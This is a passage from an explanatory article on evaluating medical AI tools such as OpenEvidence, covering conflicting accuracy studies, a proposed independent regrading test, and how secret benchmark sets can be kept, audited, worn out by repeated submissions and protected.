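The studies also used different criteria. Only the NYU team graded clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point, and only Feng and colleagues graded sources and ease of verification, which are among the main selling points of a tool that searches medical literature. The NYU team describes OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable with that of the other systems, while Feng and colleagues found a moderate lead for OpenEvidence, so the results on accuracy conflict less than the headlines suggest.

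Specialist graders may partly explain that difference, because they could notice errors that other physicians miss. But they may be worse at judging what is useful to the person asking. Clinicians often ask about areas outside their own specialty, according to an analysis of 270 million OpenEvidence queries described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the same research. A cardiologist asking about a rash may need explanations that a dermatologist finds unnecessary.

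The updated results for NOHARM, the benchmark based on Stanford's electronic consultations, are closer to Feng and colleagues' findings. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence was one of the four clinical tools that made fewer severe errors than any general model. The clinical tools answered through their APIs, and the cases came from neither OpenEvidence nor a GPT service, so it is less likely that OpenEvidence's good result depended on its own users' queries. But NOHARM measures severe errors in written plans, so it can't show whether the tools give better everyday answers.

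### A test that could settle it

A cheap first step is to have one independent panel regrade the existing answers. Feng and colleagues have published theirs, and the NYU team could share its February answers privately. The panel should include specialists and non-specialists, none of them recruited by OpenEvidence or NYU. Each physician would score some answers one at a time and compare others in pairs, using the same criteria for both question sets.

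If this panel still preferred the general models on RCQ and OpenEvidence on Real-POCQi, differences between the original graders or their grading methods could not explain the opposite results. If it preferred the general models on both question sets, or OpenEvidence on both, those differences would be the likely cause.

The panel would then need new answers to separate the effect of the questions from that of the tool versions. Every system should answer both query sets in the same week, with the same prompt and search settings. OpenEvidence should answer each query through both its website and its API, so that the panel can measure the effect of the access route.

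| Result with the same versions and panel | Most likely reason for the original conflict |
|---|---|
| General models win on RCQ and OpenEvidence wins on Real-POCQi | The source of the questions |
| OpenEvidence wins on both | OpenEvidence's February version, its website or the NYU grading |
| General models win on both | The grading that OpenEvidence organised, or later changes to the tools |
| OpenEvidence wins only through its API | The access route |

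RCQ is a little small for comparing results between query sets. Suppose OpenEvidence wins 40% of its comparisons with Gemini on one set and loses 20%, a lead of 20 points. Detecting a 20-point change in that lead on another set, with 80% power, takes about 220 queries from each source if one physician compares each pair of answers. NYU would need to add at least 120 queries, preferably a random sample from a fixed period. Having several physicians judge each pair would somewhat reduce the number of queries needed.

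A third set of questions should come from clinicians who write them down before choosing a tool, so that the questions aren't limited to those that one company's users thought suited its product. This set would give the best estimate of which tool is better for ordinary clinical questions, while the other two would mainly help explain the earlier results.

The new test would have to use current products. In September 2026, OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians and announced that another, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, had told Palmer that the company would grant researchers API access case by case, but not for multiple-choice benchmarks. He also wanted the company to be able to comment on how researchers ran their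 tests. An independent panel could accept comments on a published plan before the test begins, as long as the company does not control the questions, the grading or the decision to publish.

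## Keeping a test set secret while letting others check it

Every owner of a test set has to choose whether to publish it. Anyone can regrade the answers to the published Real-POCQi queries, but developers can also train their next models on them. NYU has not published RCQ, which makes it harder to train on, but readers have to trust the team's account of it.

Publishing a test set makes many checks possible, such as the physicians' review of MedQA's answer key. Warner and colleagues built their Medmarks suite entirely from open benchmarks, so they could shuffle the answer options to see whether the order mattered. On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs with different orders, compared with 2 points between runs with the same order.

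Open code also helps others check results, but only on the questions they can access. Gu and colleagues released code that tests models on image questions with the images removed. Others have rerun it on newer models, but they had to leave out the copyrighted questions.

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how publishing a test set can make scores on it misleading. The researchers trained versions of T5, an older Google language model, on nine of the ten parts of HELM Lite, a public benchmark. The models scored well on the leaderboard but did not generalise to the part left out.

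### How a secret set wears out

A company can wear out a secret set without any leak, by trying several versions of a model on it and keeping the best. If the versions are equally good and make independent errors, the winner's score will be too high by about

c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of items and c depends on the number of versions. For 20 versions, c is 1.87. With a true accuracy of 90% and 500 items, the best version will score about 92.5% on average.

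| Versions tried | Excess on 500 items (points) | Excess on 2,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Versions of one model usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the excess. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores cuts the excess in half. The excess is also smaller if one version really is much better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one scores highest.

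A leaderboard's top score is also likely to be too high when the models come from different companies. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which drugs the government subsidises, and warns that the leader's score is the highest of 28 noisy estimates. The leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 questions right. Only GPT-6 Astra came close, with 126, so the leader's score is probably only slightly too high, by about 1.3 percentage points if the two models are equally good and make independent errors.

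A developer who deliberately exploits the scores can inflate a result much more. Suppose a secret set has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 400 programs that each answer by a different random rule. They all score about 50%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then builds a final program that gives the majority answer of all 400. The final program would score about 76% on the secret set but about 50% on new questions.

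### Limiting what a score reveals

The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. Allowing two versions instead of 20 would cut the excess in the first example from 2.5 points to 0.8. The limit has to apply to each developer rather than each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed to keep a leaderboard accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

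Another remedy is to give coarser feedback. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best. In the example with random programs, almost all 400 submissions would then get the reply "no improvement", and the developer would not know which answers to reverse.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method called Thresholdout, which compares a result on open data with the result on hidden data. If the two are close, the developer gets only the open result. Otherwise, the developer gets the hidden result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the system returns no more results. A medical benchmark with public and private parts could work the same way.

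Ordinary use seems to do less harm than these worst cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements, which has much the same effect as Blum and Hardt's rule.

That protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four general benchmarks by submitting random rules for sending each question to one of two language models, then combining the rules by majority vote. When the feedback showed only new records for the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This happened in 95% of trials when the feedback gave the task scores of every submission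 that no earlier one had dominated.

The attacks needed thousands of submissions, so a strict limit on submissions would have stopped them. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. But medical benchmarks often report separate scores for each specialty or type of task. A benchmark's owner could give developers only the overall score while they are still choosing a version, and publish the detailed scores later.

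Those later scores should come from a second secret set, which the owner uses only once, after the developer has chosen the final version. In the first example, the winning version would average 92.5% on the first set and 90% on the second. If the developer then revises the model and asks for another score, the second set also starts to become less reliable as a test.

### Who holds the questions

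Limiting feedback does not stop the questions from leaking, and it does not let outsiders check the answers. Test set owners use several other arrangements for these purposes.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public sample, private remainder | Outsiders can inspect some items and keys | Whether the private items are as good |
| Marker string in each file | Developers can filter the file out, and testers can check whether a model recites the string | Copies that lack the string |
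| Gated access | Most automated scraping is blocked | Leaks by people with access |
| A third party runs the models | The developer cannot hide a bad result | Whether the third party is reliable |
| Software sent to hospitals | Patient records stay where they are | Models that run only on a company's servers |
| Contract against retaining prompts | The company may not keep the questions | Outsiders cannot confirm that it complies |
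| Scheduled replacement and retirement | Each set has less time to leak or wear out | Whether scores on different editions are comparable |

*AusClinBench* has 30 public items and 112 hidden ones. Epstein found that the answer key to one of the public items was wrong. The key took the duration of preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current answer and were marked wrong.

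If the 30 public items were a random sample and this was the only fault, the share of hidden items with faulty keys could be anywhere from almost zero to 17%, or about 19 of the 112. Even a perfect sample of 30 would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the keys alone, and nobody has independently reviewed them yet. Two more wrong keys among the answers marked correct for the leader would change the benchmark's main verdict from undecided to a finding that the leader falls short of 95%.

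Splitting a test set into public and hidden parts can also help detect contamination. Models in Epstein's test scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items than on the hidden ones, so the public items gave them no visible advantage. The comparison is more informative for models trained after publication, because earlier ones could not have learned from the public part. Wu and colleagues mark the models they tested after releasing NOHARM's public cases, so readers can make this comparison.

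Testing a commercial model usually means sending it the questions. Where a company offers them, *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, uses terms that forbid keeping the prompts or training on them. Epstein had data collection switched off for 25 of the 28 models. The other three, all Claude models, ran through a subscription that has no such setting for individual requests, and all 112 hidden items were sent through it. Epstein therefore cannot guarantee that the items will stay out of that developer's future training data.

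A third party can keep its questions from the developer if the developer hands over the model. The United Nations' *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018) proposed a system based on a secret test set. Companies would train on public data and their own data, and the organisers would run the test. NIST's 2026 programme also uses data that developers cannot access. Companies may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models, though. The third party would then, like other testers, need a contract that bars the developer from retaining prompts.

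Patient records can stay at the hospital if the software is sent there instead. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals compare public benchmarks with their own records and report only how well each benchmark matches local practice. Researchers would learn which benchmarks to trust without seeing any patient's notes. However, they would have to trust that each hospital had run the comparison correctly, so it would help if every site used the same software and produced the same kind of log.

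### Opening the set later

Test questions can be kept secret while they are in use and published later. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) proposes PeerBench, a supervised testing system that replaces some of its questions in each round and publishes the old ones after a delay. Outsiders can then check the old questions and their answer keys, and recalculate past scores without any question whose key was wrong.

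Outsiders also need to know that the published questions are the ones the models answered. The owner can prove this with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code. If the owner publishes the hash before the test and the file afterwards, anyone can check that they match. Epstein suggests publishing a hash of the hidden items and putting a marker string in the public ones to help with later contamination checks.

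Publishing a separate hash for each question would let an outside auditor pick 30 questions at random to check while the test was still running. The owner would have to reveal exactly those questions and could not swap in better ones, and the rest would stay secret. The owner should add a random string to each question before hashing it, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess at the wording.

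The right time to retire a set is harder to decide. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) recommends giving every score a date after which someone must test the model again, and cites a shelf life of six to twelve months for fixed public sets. That range seems too general to apply to every medical benchmark. A heavily used public set may need replacing sooner, while a private one that each developer has used once could last for years if someone keeps its answers up to date.

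### Open suites or national testing

Warner and colleagues argue for complete openness. They criticize MedHELM for relying largely on proprietary data that other researchers cannot use to replicate its results. Their own suite, Medmarks, leaves out benchmarks that require a data agreement, such as those based on MIMIC, and all 30 of its benchmarks are free to download.

Anyone can therefore repeat the test exactly, but only on the same questions. Eight of the benchmarks, including MedQA, also come with training questions, which Warner and colleagues offer for training medical models. If a model is trained on them, a better score on the matching test is only internal validation. The paper's stated limitations include the lack of images and the limited coverage of safety, but not contamination.

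*The Open Benchmark Paradox Must Be Resolved through Sovereign Medical Evaluation*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that national health authorities run private tests that update automatically from live medical data and changes in the law. It argues that publishing test data makes contamination inevitable, that fixed test sets become outdated as guidelines change, and that global averages don't account for local law and ethics.

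To support the first argument, the paper reports an audit of leading models using recent medical exam data and concludes that contamination was highly probable. But contamination does not always raise scores, so the audit is a reason to collect new questions, but it does not show that public benchmarks have lost their value.

Local tests can detect mistakes that an American licensing exam would miss. On one hidden item in *AusClinBench*, about a vaccine for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, 25 of the 28 models gave an older Australian rule. On another, eight gave an antibiotic dose from foreign guidance. Epstein wants an organisation to hold the hidden items and retest models as the rules change.

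Giving the questions to a health authority would still leave the auditing problem, because the authority's answer key could also be wrong and automatic updates might not catch the error. *AusClinBench* has an automated check that reopens each source and confirms that the quoted rule is still there. It missed the rheumatic fever error, presumably because the 2017 review still contained the rule after a newer guideline had replaced it. A company whose model failed would need a way to challenge the key, and hospitals would need a way to find out whether a model had passed because of an error in the key.

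Repeated attempts would also be a problem, even if the authority announced only whether a model had passed. Suppose the pass mark is 90% on 500 questions and a model's true accuracy is 88%. The model has about a 10% chance of passing. If the company submits ten equally good versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The authority would have to limit each company's attempts, including any made through its customers, or use new questions each time.

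A national test would be more convincing if the authority let independent clinicians draw random questions for review and published each set after retiring it. Records that could identify patients would have to stay private, so reviewers would need to examine them inside the authority's secure system. PeerBench is designed to work alongside open benchmarks, and a national test could do the same. Researchers would use the open sets to find faults in methods, while the private set would provide the official score.

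### What an owner should publish

MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria, covers a medical benchmark's life from design to long-term management. When its developers audited 56 medical benchmarks, they found that contamination risks often went unaddressed. For a secret set, the owner's documentation matters even more, because readers can't inspect the questions. It should include:

- the source and dates of the items, the rules for choosing them, and the number in each specialty
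- who wrote the answer key, who reviewed it, and how often the reviewers disagreed
- the prompts, the scoring code, and a comparison of any automated grader with physicians
- a random sample of items with their answers, and a hash for each of the others
- every model version tested, with the date and the number of attempts by each developer, including attempts that the developer did not announce
- how the questions reached each model, and whether the company could keep them
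- all corrections to the key, and their effect on past scores
- the owner's financial interests, and the date when the set will retire

Epstein gives a history of every release and discloses that the pass mark rose from 90% to 95% after some results were known. It also explains that the higher mark made it easier to conclude that models fail, and that this conclusion would have kept the project going. Readers can take this into account without seeing any of the hidden questions.

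*InclusionMed* (2026), which selects medical benchmarks for a combined index, judges public and private ones by the same six criteria, using their documentation and linked sources. Such a review can find a missing explanation or an unsuitable scoring rule, but finding a wrong answer in the key requires access to the items. *M-GATE* argues that readers can trust its scores without seeing the items because its automated judges were validated against professional annotators. That validation supports the grading but does not show that the hidden items are sound.

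Results for each question are the hardest to handle because they help outsiders compare models and spot doubtful answer keys, but also give developers the most detailed feedback possible. While the test set is in use, its owner can share these results with an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, then publish them with the questions after retiring the set.
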